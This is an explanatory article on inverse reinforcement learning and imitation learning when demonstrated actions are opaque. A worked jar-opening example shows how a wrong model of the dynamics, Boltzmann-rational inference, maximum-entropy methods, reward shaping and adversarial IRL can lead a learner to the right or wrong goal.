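# Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation when demonstrated actions are unfamiliar or opaque

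## Why the purpose of an action can be hard to see

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, so that nobody has to write them down by hand (Arora and Doshi, 2018). It overlaps with imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill from someone who already has it. Both start from recorded behaviour, which consists of movements and events but does not include their purpose, so the machine has to infer it.

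Suppose a person holds the lid of a jar under hot water, then twists it off. Most adults see at once that the water was meant to loosen the lid by making the metal expand. A learner that knows water cleans things, but not that heat loosens lids, may well conclude that the person wanted to wash the lid and that opening the jar was a separate task. Nothing in the recording contradicts this, so the learner can register every movement correctly and still get the purpose wrong.

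### The basic terms

The person at the tap is the demonstrator, the system that watches is the learner, and the recording is a demonstration. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here how tight, warm and clean the lid is. An *action* is what the demonstrator does in that state, such as running the tap or twisting. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after an action in a given state, usually written p(s′ | s, a). For this jar, twisting a cold lid usually leaves it stuck, and twisting a warm one usually opens it. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions: cold tight lid, hold it under the water, warm lid, twist, open jar.

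A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. One person's policy might be to try twisting first and go to the tap only when that fails. A *reward function*, r(s, a), is a numerical score that represents what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. It might give one point for opening the jar and nothing for anything else. Later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones, by a discount factor β between 0 and 1, and a perfectly rational demonstrator follows the policy that maximises the expected total:

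E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) present this framework, the Markov decision process, as one that machine learning shares with a branch of econometrics. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that scores well on it. IRL instead starts with the trajectories and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

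The formula also shows where the jar learner went wrong. If the only reward is for opening the jar, the rinse itself earns nothing. It is worth doing because it raises the chance that a later twist succeeds, and that chance depends on the dynamics. A learner with the wrong model of the dynamics cannot trace the rinse's value to the later twist, so it will tend to assign a reward to the rinse itself or treat the rinse as a mistake.

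Imitation learning means learning to behave as the demonstrator does, with or without inferring a reward function. *Behavioural cloning* is imitation learning without that inference. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy (such as a neural network), choosing a measure of how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and adjusting the policy until the difference is small. Applied to the jar, this produces something like "if the lid is cold and tight, hold it under the tap; if it is warm, twist it". This policy includes no goal, and small errors can lead the learner into situations that no demonstration covered.

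*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes "how" an expert solves a task from "why" the expert behaves that way. A driving example from Gammelli and colleagues illustrates the difference. An expert demonstrates some fast routes across a city. A behavioural clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never visited. An IRL system could instead infer that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, then plan new routes that favour such roads.

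### Three sources of difficulty

**The learner does not know what an action does.** The jar example had this problem, which the standard IRL formulation rules out by assumption. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum about how IRL goes wrong, Steinhardt and Evans point out that the usual formulation gives the learner the dynamics, along with separate states and actions. That is reasonable when an expert parks a car, since a simulator can supply the dynamics and instruments can log the steering and braking. The assumption fails when the learner has to work from YouTube videos or history books.

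They also describe a mistake similar to the washing one. An observer who wrongly believes that an agent could have taken some action may infer that the agent strongly prefers not to take it. The jar is a fairly good example. A learner that wrongly thinks cold lids twist off easily would believe the person could have opened the jar right away. Since she ran the tap instead, the learner would conclude that she valued the water for its own sake.

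**The learner cannot see the action, or cannot perform it.** The cap of a child-safe medicine bottle unlocks only if the user pushes or squeezes in the right place. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a review of common sense in artificial intelligence, notes that on video this looks almost the same as opening an ordinary bottle. A robot that copies what it saw will probably leave out the push or squeeze. *A Reconfigurable Data Glove for Reconstructing Physical and Virtual Grasps* (2023) reports a test with three bottles, one plain and two with safety locks. Vision alone was not enough to tell the openings apart, but force sensors in the demonstrator's glove picked up the difference. For instance, the pinch-to-open cap needed more force from the thumb. A Baxter robot then learned to open the bottles from the glove's data.

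In *OSMO*, Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) extend the idea with a glove that has twelve tactile sensors across the fingertips and palm. The human and the robot wear the same glove, and the robot carried out a contact-rich task after training on human demonstrations alone. In this one task, touch was the missing signal, and adding it was enough for the robot to learn from the demonstrations.

Differences between the demonstrator's body and the learner's can cause problems even when the record of the demonstration is complete. In an example from the review *Dark, Beyond Deep*, a human swings a hammer and a robot with a two-finger gripper copies the swing. The gripper cannot hold the handle firmly, so the hammer slips and the attempt fails. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. But an observer who cannot perform an action may still recognize its purpose. The same review describes five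 experiments in which three-month-old infants, who could not yet reach for objects themselves, watched other people do so. When the reach changed the object on contact, the infants looked longer at inefficient reaches than at efficient ones, which the experimenters took as a sign that the infants saw the reaches as goal-directed.

An action is *unfamiliar* if the learner cannot perform it or does not know its effects. It is *opaque* if the learner cannot tell from the record and its own knowledge what the action contributes to the goal. The hammer blow is unfamiliar to the gripper, but its effect on the nail is plain. The child-safe squeeze can be opaque even to a robot that has squeezed many things, because the camera did not capture it.

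**The payoff comes late or outside the record.** If the camera stops after the rinse, even a learner that understands physics perfectly has to guess whether a twist followed. *Dark, Beyond Deep* gives the example of a person reaching for a cup, which looks the same whether she means to fill it or clean it. Large datasets have the same gap. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a student whose web history shows months of course notes and Wikipedia pages. The exam and the internship it led to happened offline, so most of what the studying was for is missing from the record.

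A long delay between an action and its goal can hide the goal even when the record is complete. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but if a few small errors elsewhere in the model push its score below 99, a learner that selects for predictive accuracy will pick the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge the objection that someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who studies for fun, and that a good model should be able to use the difference. They reply that cruder models have sometimes predicted better than models with a sounder basis. For example, simple word-sequence models of language predicted text better than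 models built on grammatical trees. This is an analogy and not a result about IRL, but it shows that a richer explanation will not automatically predict better.

These difficulties need different remedies. A force-sensing glove can help a learner detect a squeeze hidden under someone's palm, while recognizing that heat loosens metal requires some knowledge of thermal expansion. Neither the glove nor that knowledge would recover a twist that happened after the recording ended.

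### Movement, effect and goal

If a demonstrator warms the lid of a jar to open it, a learner trying to imitate this can copy the movements, such as the grip, the path of the hand and the turn of the wrist. It can instead reproduce their effect, a warm lid, or pursue the goal, an open jar, by whatever means it has.

Psychologists drew similar distinctions long before roboticists did, but their labels vary between sources. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) uses *mimicry* for copying an action without regard to the intention behind it, *emulation* for reaching the same goal by different actions, and *imitation* for copying the action in pursuit of the goal. *The SocialAI School* (2023) uses *imitation* for learning the means, *emulation* for learning the ends, and *overimitation* for children's habit of repeating steps that don't contribute to the outcome. The plain words *movement*, *effect*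 and *goal* are safer than these labels.

With the original jar in its original place, all three strategies open it. They come apart as soon as something changes.

| What changes | Copy the movements | Reproduce the effect (a warm lid) | Pursue the goal (an open jar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jar stands half a metre to the left | The hand closes on air | The jar opens | The jar opens |
| The tap runs cold, but there is a kettle | The lid stays cold and stuck | Hot water from the kettle loosens it | The kettle works, and so does a rubber grip |
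| The lid is already loose | The jar opens after a pointless rinse | The jar opens after a pointless rinse | One twist opens it |
| The jar has a press-and-turn safety cap | The cap stays shut | The cap is warm and stays shut | Pressing while turning opens it, if the learner knows how such caps work |

Robots constantly face the situation in the top row. According to *Robotic Imitation of Human Actions* (2024), it is close to impossible for a robot to follow a human's exact motion when its body is different and the objects are in different places. NICOL, the robot in that work, has more arm joints than a person. The system therefore extracts the order of the actions and the goal of each one from the demonstration, and the robot finds its own movements. *Dark, Beyond Deep* describes a related approach in which a robot looks for actions that exert similar forces and change the object in the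 same way as the human's, though they may look quite different.

An action's effect is easy to confuse with its goal, partly because one effect can serve another. The person warms the lid to open the jar, and opens the jar to make lunch. The difference is clearest when an attempt fails. If the person rinses and twists the lid but it will not budge, an observer has no open jar to reproduce but can still infer the goal. *Dark, Beyond Deep* cites work in which eighteen-month-old children inferred and carried out what an adult was trying to do, even though the adult repeatedly failed.

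Pursuing the goal is the best policy in every case in the table, provided the learner has the right goal. Inferring goals makes a learner more flexible, but it also lets the learner fail by pursuing the wrong one. A learner that took the rinse for washing would do worse than one that only copied. Given a sink with a sponge, it might scrub the lid, skip the twist and stop with the jar still shut, because a clean lid was the goal it had inferred. A learner that copied both steps without understanding either would have opened the jar.

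### Origins and uses

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach skills to machines and to find out what natural systems such as animals are optimising, but warned that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can sometimes perform well despite this ambiguity. It assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Economists had been working on a similar problem for some time, and in 1987 Rust had published on estimating preferences from people's choices over time.

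Rawat and Rust repeat a remark from earlier work that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can demonstrate both tasks without being able to write down a score for either, so a robot can instead infer the reward from their demonstrations. An inferred reward also lets the robot find its own way of doing the task, which matters because, as Gammelli and colleagues note, the expert's best policy may not be the best for a machine with a different body or capabilities.

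Researchers who study human preferences often want to know the inferred goal itself. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. The economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the old tax, then computed how people with those preferences would act under other rates. Google Maps applied IRL to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of the method. Preferences are relatively easy to infer here because the road network fixes where each turn leads, the trip data show which turns people took, and most of what a traveller cares about on a journey happens before it ends.

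If a robot misunderstands a demonstration of opening a jar, the jar stays shut and the error is easy to see. Errors about human values are harder to detect because nobody observes the values directly, and a system that infers the wrong ones may still predict people's recorded behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans took up this subject because Russell and others had proposed IRL as a way for future AI systems, much more powerful than any person, to learn human values.

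## Scoring possible goals against observed behaviour

Almost all IRL methods run the same loop. The learner proposes a reward function, works out how an agent with that reward would act, compares the result with the recorded behaviour, and revises the proposal. Methods differ in whether they compare single actions, totals over a trajectory or entire paths, and in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the record equally well.

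As with the jar, a wrong model of the dynamics leads to wrong predictions of how such an agent would act, and the error carries over into the later steps.

### Goals as hypotheses

People make mistakes, so a learner that demanded the best possible action at every step would reject the true goal at the demonstrator's first slip. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used a softer rule. Write Q\*(s, a, R) for the total reward an agent can expect if the reward function is R, it takes action a in state s, and it acts optimally from then on. The demonstrator then chooses each action with probability

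P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s, b, R))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. A demonstrator who follows this rule is *Boltzmann-rational*. The number α expresses how far the learner trusts the demonstrator's competence. At α = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and at a very high α she almost always picks the best action. At α = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

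Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is pursuing the reward and not exploring, and that her policy stays the same over time. The probabilities of her separate choices can then simply be multiplied, and Bayes' rule turns them into a posterior, the learner's degree of belief in each reward after seeing the record:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The sum in the denominator of the choice rule changes with R, so the learner has to keep it when comparing two goals. Without it, the goal with larger values would tend to score higher.

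The prior, P(R), represents what the learner believed about the reward before seeing the demonstrations. A prior concentrated near zero suits problems where most states probably carry no reward. For planning tasks with a few valuable end states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours very low and very high rewards over middling ones. They also proved that Ng and Russell's original 2000 algorithm, which is not probabilistic, picks the most probable reward under one particular prior concentrated near zero, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

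A learner that must act while unsure of the goal can average the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this minimises the expected loss.

They tested the method on random simulated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two deliberately imperfect demonstrators. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it found the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered both the rewards and good policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. However, the learner had the correct dynamics in every test.

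### The jar, worked through

Suppose the learner assigns equal prior probability to two possible goals, "open the jar" and "clean the lid". Opening the jar is worth 10 under the first goal, and a clean lid is worth 3 under the second. Heating the lid under the hot tap also cleans it, but subtracts 1 for time and trouble under either goal. The demonstrator first chooses between heating the lid and twisting it cold. If she heats it, she then chooses between twisting and stopping. There is no discounting, and α is 1.

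Twisting a cold lid opens the jar with probability 0.2, and twisting a heated lid opens it with probability 0.8. The informed learner knows both probabilities. The uninformed learner knows that water cleans things but believes that heating the lid leaves the probability at 0.2. Both learners watch the same person heat the lid and then twist it.

| | "Open", informed learner | "Open", uninformed learner | "Clean", either learner |
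|---|---|---|---|
| Value of heating | −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7 | −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Value of twisting cold | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0 |
| Probability of heating | e⁷/(e⁷ + e²) = 0.993 | e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.269 | e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.881 |
| Value of then twisting | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of then stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of then twisting | e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁰) = 0.9997 | e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.881 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
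| Probability of both choices | 0.993 | 0.237 | 0.440 |

The values of twisting and stopping exclude rewards and costs that the heating step has already fixed, since these are the same for both options. Someone who only wants a clean lid gains and loses nothing by twisting it after heating, so the rule gives her an even chance of twisting or stopping.

Because the prior is even, the posterior on "open the jar" is its probability divided by the sum for the two goals. After the heating step:

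- uninformed: 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.881) = 0.23
- informed: 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.881) = 0.53

After the twist:

- uninformed: 0.237 / (0.237 + 0.440) = 0.35
- informed: 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.440) = 0.69

Odds give a quick check. For the uninformed learner, heating multiplies the odds on "open" by 0.269/0.881 = 0.31, and the twist multiplies them by 0.881/0.5 = 1.76. The resulting odds are 0.54 to 1, a probability of 0.35. For the informed learner, the factors are 1.13 and 2.00, which give odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

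The informed learner gets very little evidence from the heating, because someone who wanted a clean lid would probably heat it too. Most of its evidence comes from the twist. The uninformed learner also counts the twist in favour of opening, but it has already counted the heating as strong evidence against that goal. As far as it knows, a person who wanted the jar open would have skipped the heating and twisted the lid straight away.

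Both learners correctly applied the same valid rule of inference, but the uninformed learner favoured the wrong goal because its model of the dynamics was wrong. More data of the same kind makes this worse. After five identical and independent demonstrations, the uninformed learner's belief in "open the jar" falls to 0.04, while the informed learner's rises to 0.98. Trusting the demonstrator more also makes it worse. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the uninformed learner's belief after a single demonstration from 0.35 to 0.19.

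Even a little knowledge of physics helps the learner a lot here. If it believed that heating raised the chance of opening only from 0.2 to 0.3, it would already assign a probability of 0.52 to "open the jar" after one demonstration. It would be badly wrong about the size of the effect, but knowing that heating helps would be enough to make this goal more likely than not.

Each learner now starts with an open jar that has a dirty lid and follows the best policy for its averaged reward. The uninformed learner assigns probability 0.65 to the goal "clean the lid", so it values a clean lid at 0.65 × 3 = 1.95. This exceeds the penalty for rinsing, so it rinses the lid. The informed learner values a clean lid at about 0.92 and leaves the dirty lid alone.

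The calculation above uses only the demonstrator's choices, but the learner could have caught its mistake by looking at the outcomes. If the jar opened in all five demonstrations, the chance of that under the uninformed learner's own dynamics was 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. The "full likelihood" that Rawat and Rust describe includes the probability of each observed next state, so such outcomes can serve as evidence about the dynamics. A learner that treats its dynamics as given cannot use this evidence.

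### Matching totals

Abbeel and Ng compared totals and not single choices. Their weighted-sum reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state, such as whether a car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane, and w holds the weights. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

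Here γ is the discount factor, written β elsewhere. The expected reward of a policy is w · μ(π), so policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected reward for any weights. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected reward is also within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so the algorithm does not need the expert's true reward.

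Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its totals. It then looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it finds the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and searches again. Afterwards, someone can inspect the collection and choose a policy, or the learner can pick one at random before each run, with the odds set so that the average totals come close to the expert's.

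Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends. The numbers of rounds and demonstrations that guarantee success both grow slightly faster than the number of features, and with the square of the planning horizon. They also showed that if the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the listed features, but not exactly equal to one, the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest difference between the two.

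This is a strong result when only performance matters. It is less useful for learning the goal itself, because the final weights only separate the expert from some other policies and may not reflect what the expert cares about. Many policies and mixtures of policies can also produce the same totals, and the method has no principled way to choose among them.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a way. Among all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, the learner takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. This distribution shows no preference for one path over another beyond what the totals require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has a simple form:

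P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) lists the path's feature totals, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action rule doesn't have this property. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a road before splitting. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of a third. The action-by-action rule divides the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. This distortion, known as *label bias*, can make the most rewarding behaviour less probable than an inferior one.

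The jar example shows this on a small scale. Under "clean the lid", heating and then either twisting or stopping is worth 2, while twisting without heating is worth 0. Each heating sequence should therefore be e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the cold twist. In the table above, each is only 3.7 times as likely, because the two sequences split the probability assigned to heating at the first step.

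**The gradient.** To fit the weights, the learner climbs the likelihood of the demonstrations. The slope turns out to be the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's:

∇L(θ) = f_demonstrator − E[f | θ]

If the demonstrator drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. When the demonstrator's counts match the model's, the slope is zero and the search stops. In a deterministic problem, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

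The jar example uses two features, "jar opened" and "lid rinsed", whose weights both start at zero. The three possible sequences (twist cold, heat then stop, heat then twist) are then equally likely. In the informed learner's model, the jar therefore opens a third of the time and the lid is rinsed two-thirds of the time. A demonstrator who always heats and then twists opens the jar 80 per cent of the time in the long run and always rinses the lid. The slope is therefore 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47 for opening and 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 for rinsing, so both weights rise. As they keep rising, the model's counts approach the demonstrator's.

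Whatever weights the uninformed learner tries, a gap of at least 0.6 remains, because no policy in its model opens the jar more than 20 per cent of the time. This failure is more useful than the Bayesian learner's, because a persistent gap is a sign that something in the model is wrong.

**When outcomes are uncertain.** The 2008 method handled chance with an approximation that weights each path by the probability of its outcomes. Rawat and Rust point out that this produces a bias towards risk, which is large in the jar example. For a demonstrator who wants the jar open, the approximation gives twisting cold a weight of about 0.2 × e¹⁰ and heating a weight of about 0.8 × e⁹, so it predicts heating only 60 per cent of the time. This happens because it averages the exponentials of the rewards, and the exponential for a successful cold twist is very large. Averaging the rewards before taking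 exponentials would give 2 for twisting cold and 7 for heating, and so predict heating 99 per cent of the time.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), dealt with information that arrives step by step, such as whether the lid has come loose. *Causal* entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices and leaves out the randomness of the world. Maximising it, subject to the same matching of feature totals, leads to the *soft Bellman equations*:

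Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ)

The sum in the first line runs over next states, and the sum in the second runs over actions. The scale σ is the inverse of α. In an ordinary decision problem, the value of a state, V(s), is the value of its best action. The soft value is a little higher and gives some credit for having several good options. For instance, if σ = 1 and there are two actions, both worth 0, the soft value is log 2, or about 0.69. As σ shrinks towards zero, the soft values approach the ordinary ones.

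When these equations replace the action-by-action rule, the uninformed learner's belief in "open the jar" is 0.24 after the heating and 0.36 after the twist, and the informed learner's is 0.51 and 0.68. All four figures are within about 0.02 of the earlier results. In this example the choice of statistical model hardly matters, but the learner's knowledge of heat determines which goal it considers most probable.

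Economists had reached the same equations by assuming that a person always chooses what is best for her, but that an observer cannot see part of her reward, which might depend on a passing mood or a sore wrist. If these hidden parts follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, her choices look random to the observer and follow exactly the soft policy above. A cold twist could then be an error, as Ramachandran and Amir read it, or the right choice for reasons the camera did not record, and an observer often cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

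### A test on taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
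|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action-by-action rule | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning the drivers' preferences worked much better than assuming they wanted the fastest road, but only slightly better than the action-by-action rule. Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on the same street network they had trained them on, where the effects of actions such as turning left are known, so the results provide little evidence about learners with the wrong dynamics.

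The same model can guess a driver's destination from an unfinished trip. For each candidate destination, the learner compares the paths to it from the car's present position with all the paths to it from the starting point, then multiplies the result by how common the destination is. A taxi heading west is probably not going to a destination in the east, since that would be a very inefficient route. In one example, two western destinations remained, and the choice between them depended mainly on how often drivers went to each. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended the approach to people walking indoors and to multi-player games that involve chance.

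### What the computation costs

The jar example took only a few lines because it has two goals and at most two choices in a row. In general, the learner must solve a full decision problem for every reward it considers. Rawat and Rust give the standard operation counts. One sweep of the simplest method takes a number of operations proportional to |A| × |S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. *Policy iteration* needs far fewer rounds, but each takes about |S|³ operations. For 300,000 road segments, that would be 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per round without using the structure of the road map. Using it reduces the work, because each segment leads to only a few others. Ziebart and colleagues saved more time by considering only reasonably good routes.

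Continuous quantities make the problem much larger. If a robot's state consists of ten joint angles and the learner divides each into ten steps, there are ten billion states. Each additional joint multiplies that number by ten.

The Bayesian method requires further computation because it needs a whole distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible reward functions, changing the current one slightly at each step and accepting or rejecting the change according to its posterior probability. It also keeps the best policy for the current reward from step to step. A small change in the reward usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly optimal, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to update it.

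For each adjustment of the weights, maximum-entropy methods run a backward pass to compute the soft values and the policy, then a forward pass to compute how often that policy visits each state. *Guided cost learning* (2016) replaced the hand-written features with a neural network and ran only a few rounds of policy improvement between adjustments, which made continuous robot control feasible.

### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

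In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust call the soft framework "now prevalent" in IRL and cite a 2025 paper that credits IRL with great success in predicting trajectories for self-driving vehicles. The Google Maps system has 360 million parameters, compared with 22 features for the Pittsburgh taxis. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that interest in IRL among imitation researchers has fluctuated over the years, though new work continues to appear.

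In 2026, Lee and colleagues applied IRL to people who read serial fiction in paid episodes. They used an adversarial form of IRL, which trains a second network to tell real behaviour from the model's, to infer from each chapter's text what readers get out of it. They then used the inferred rewards to simulate other pricing schemes, and found that making weak episodes free and charging for the gripping ones would keep people reading and bring in more money.

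Much of the recent technical work is aimed at reducing the computation needed for repeated solving or at avoiding an explicit model of the dynamics. Oğuz and Bray (2026) report estimation up to a thousand times faster on the economists' version of the problem. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) work directly from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Their method is less precise than the classical approach when the form of the dynamics is known, but they say it does better when the dynamics need a rich model. GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues, 2025) also works from transitions and uses two neural networks, one for the value of each action and one for the expected value of what follows.

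These estimators would partly help the uninformed learner. If the record contains many warm lids and shows what happened when people twisted them, the learner can estimate the 0.8 from the data without knowing how heat affects metal. But it also needs to know that cold lids mostly stay shut, and it can't learn this from the record if every demonstrator heated the lid first. Kang and colleagues show that methods matching only the expert's own visits leave the values of untried actions undetermined. GLADIUS fills the gap by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is false, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong reward.

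## What behaviour cannot settle about the goal

Even with the right dynamics, the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited demonstrations, a learner cannot identify a unique reward function, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere. If a person gains nothing from any outcome, all her actions are optimal. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can therefore explain any demonstration with this reward. The Boltzmann-rational model excludes this answer, since under that model a person without preferences would pick her actions at random.

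The scale of the rewards is also uncertain, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. In the Boltzmann model, doubling all the rewards and halving α gives the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell a strong preference pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued carefully. This rarely matters, because rescaling does not change which outcomes the person prefers.

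### Moving the reward from one step to another

A more troublesome ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which changes a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + β Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. At every step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping never changes the optimal policy, and that no other class of changes to the reward has this property whatever the dynamics (recounted in Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

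A simplified jar with three states (cold lid, warm lid and open jar) shows how much shaping can change the rewards. The tap warms a cold lid. Twisting opens the jar if the lid is warm and does nothing if it is cold. A warm lid left alone goes cold, and an open jar stays open. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for each time step the jar is open. The second column of rewards below uses potentials of 0 for cold, 9 for warm and 10 for open. The third uses 8.1, 9 and 10, which are the true long-run values of the three states.

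| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Shaped by the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the cold lid | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Twist the cold lid | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Twist the warm lid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the warm lid cool | 0 | −9 | −1.71 |
| Leave the jar open, per step | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three rewards, the best behaviour is to heat the lid, twist it and leave the jar open. The middle reward gives no value to an open jar, so under it the person seems to want a warm lid for its own sake. This resembles the washing mistake, except that here the learner's model of the physics is correct.

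The last column contains no goal, only penalties for departing from what the demonstrator does. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always build a reward of this kind by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. Such a reward fits the behaviour perfectly but is useless as an account of what the demonstrator wants.

A reward function has |S| × |A| numbers, one for each action in each state, but the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one free number per state, which is the freedom Φ represents. GLADIUS therefore needs to be given the reward for one action in each state, and less would not be enough unless the learner restricts the reward in some other way.

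### Old dynamics inside a learned reward

In the original kitchen it makes no difference which of the three rewards the learner has. Suppose the learner now gets a rubber grip that can twist off even a cold lid. Under the true reward, twisting at once is worth 9 and heating first is worth 8.1, so the best plan is to twist at once. A learner that has stored the middle column as a table of states and actions still earns 8.1 for heating and nothing for twisting a cold lid, so it keeps heating.

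The learner fails worse when the boiler is broken. The action "hold the lid under the hot tap" still earns 8.1, but the water is cold and the lid never warms up, so the learner can earn 8.1 again at the next step. It stays at the tap forever, even with the grip in its other hand.

The reward of 8.1 was correct only while the tap produced warm lids. Fu and colleagues call such rewards *entangled* with the dynamics. A learner that stores reward as a function of state and action replaces Φ(s′) with the potential of the state the action used to lead to, so the stored reward stays the same when the action starts leading somewhere else. Storing rewards by next state as well would not be enough to fix this. No demonstration in the old kitchen includes a cold lid coming straight off, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward for that event.

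Fu and colleagues' remedy is to let the reward depend only on the current state. In the jar example, a person with a cold lid can end the step with a cold lid or a warm one. If the reward for having a cold lid cannot depend on which she chooses, the potentials of cold and warm must be equal. In the same way, the choice at the warm lid makes the potentials of cold and open equal. All three potentials are then equal, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

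"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves a result for cases where the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics link the states closely enough for the proof to work. In these cases, a state-only reward that accounts for the expert's behaviour also yields the right policy under any other dynamics. The paper also proves a converse, that only state-only rewards can carry over to all dynamics. Its method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains one network for the reward and a second to capture the shaping terms, then keeps only the first.

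Rawat and Rust describe a test of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on a simulated four-legged ant. When two of the ant's legs were disabled, a related method that learns only to imitate failed completely, but the reward AIRL had learned was still usable, and the ant developed a new crawling gait.

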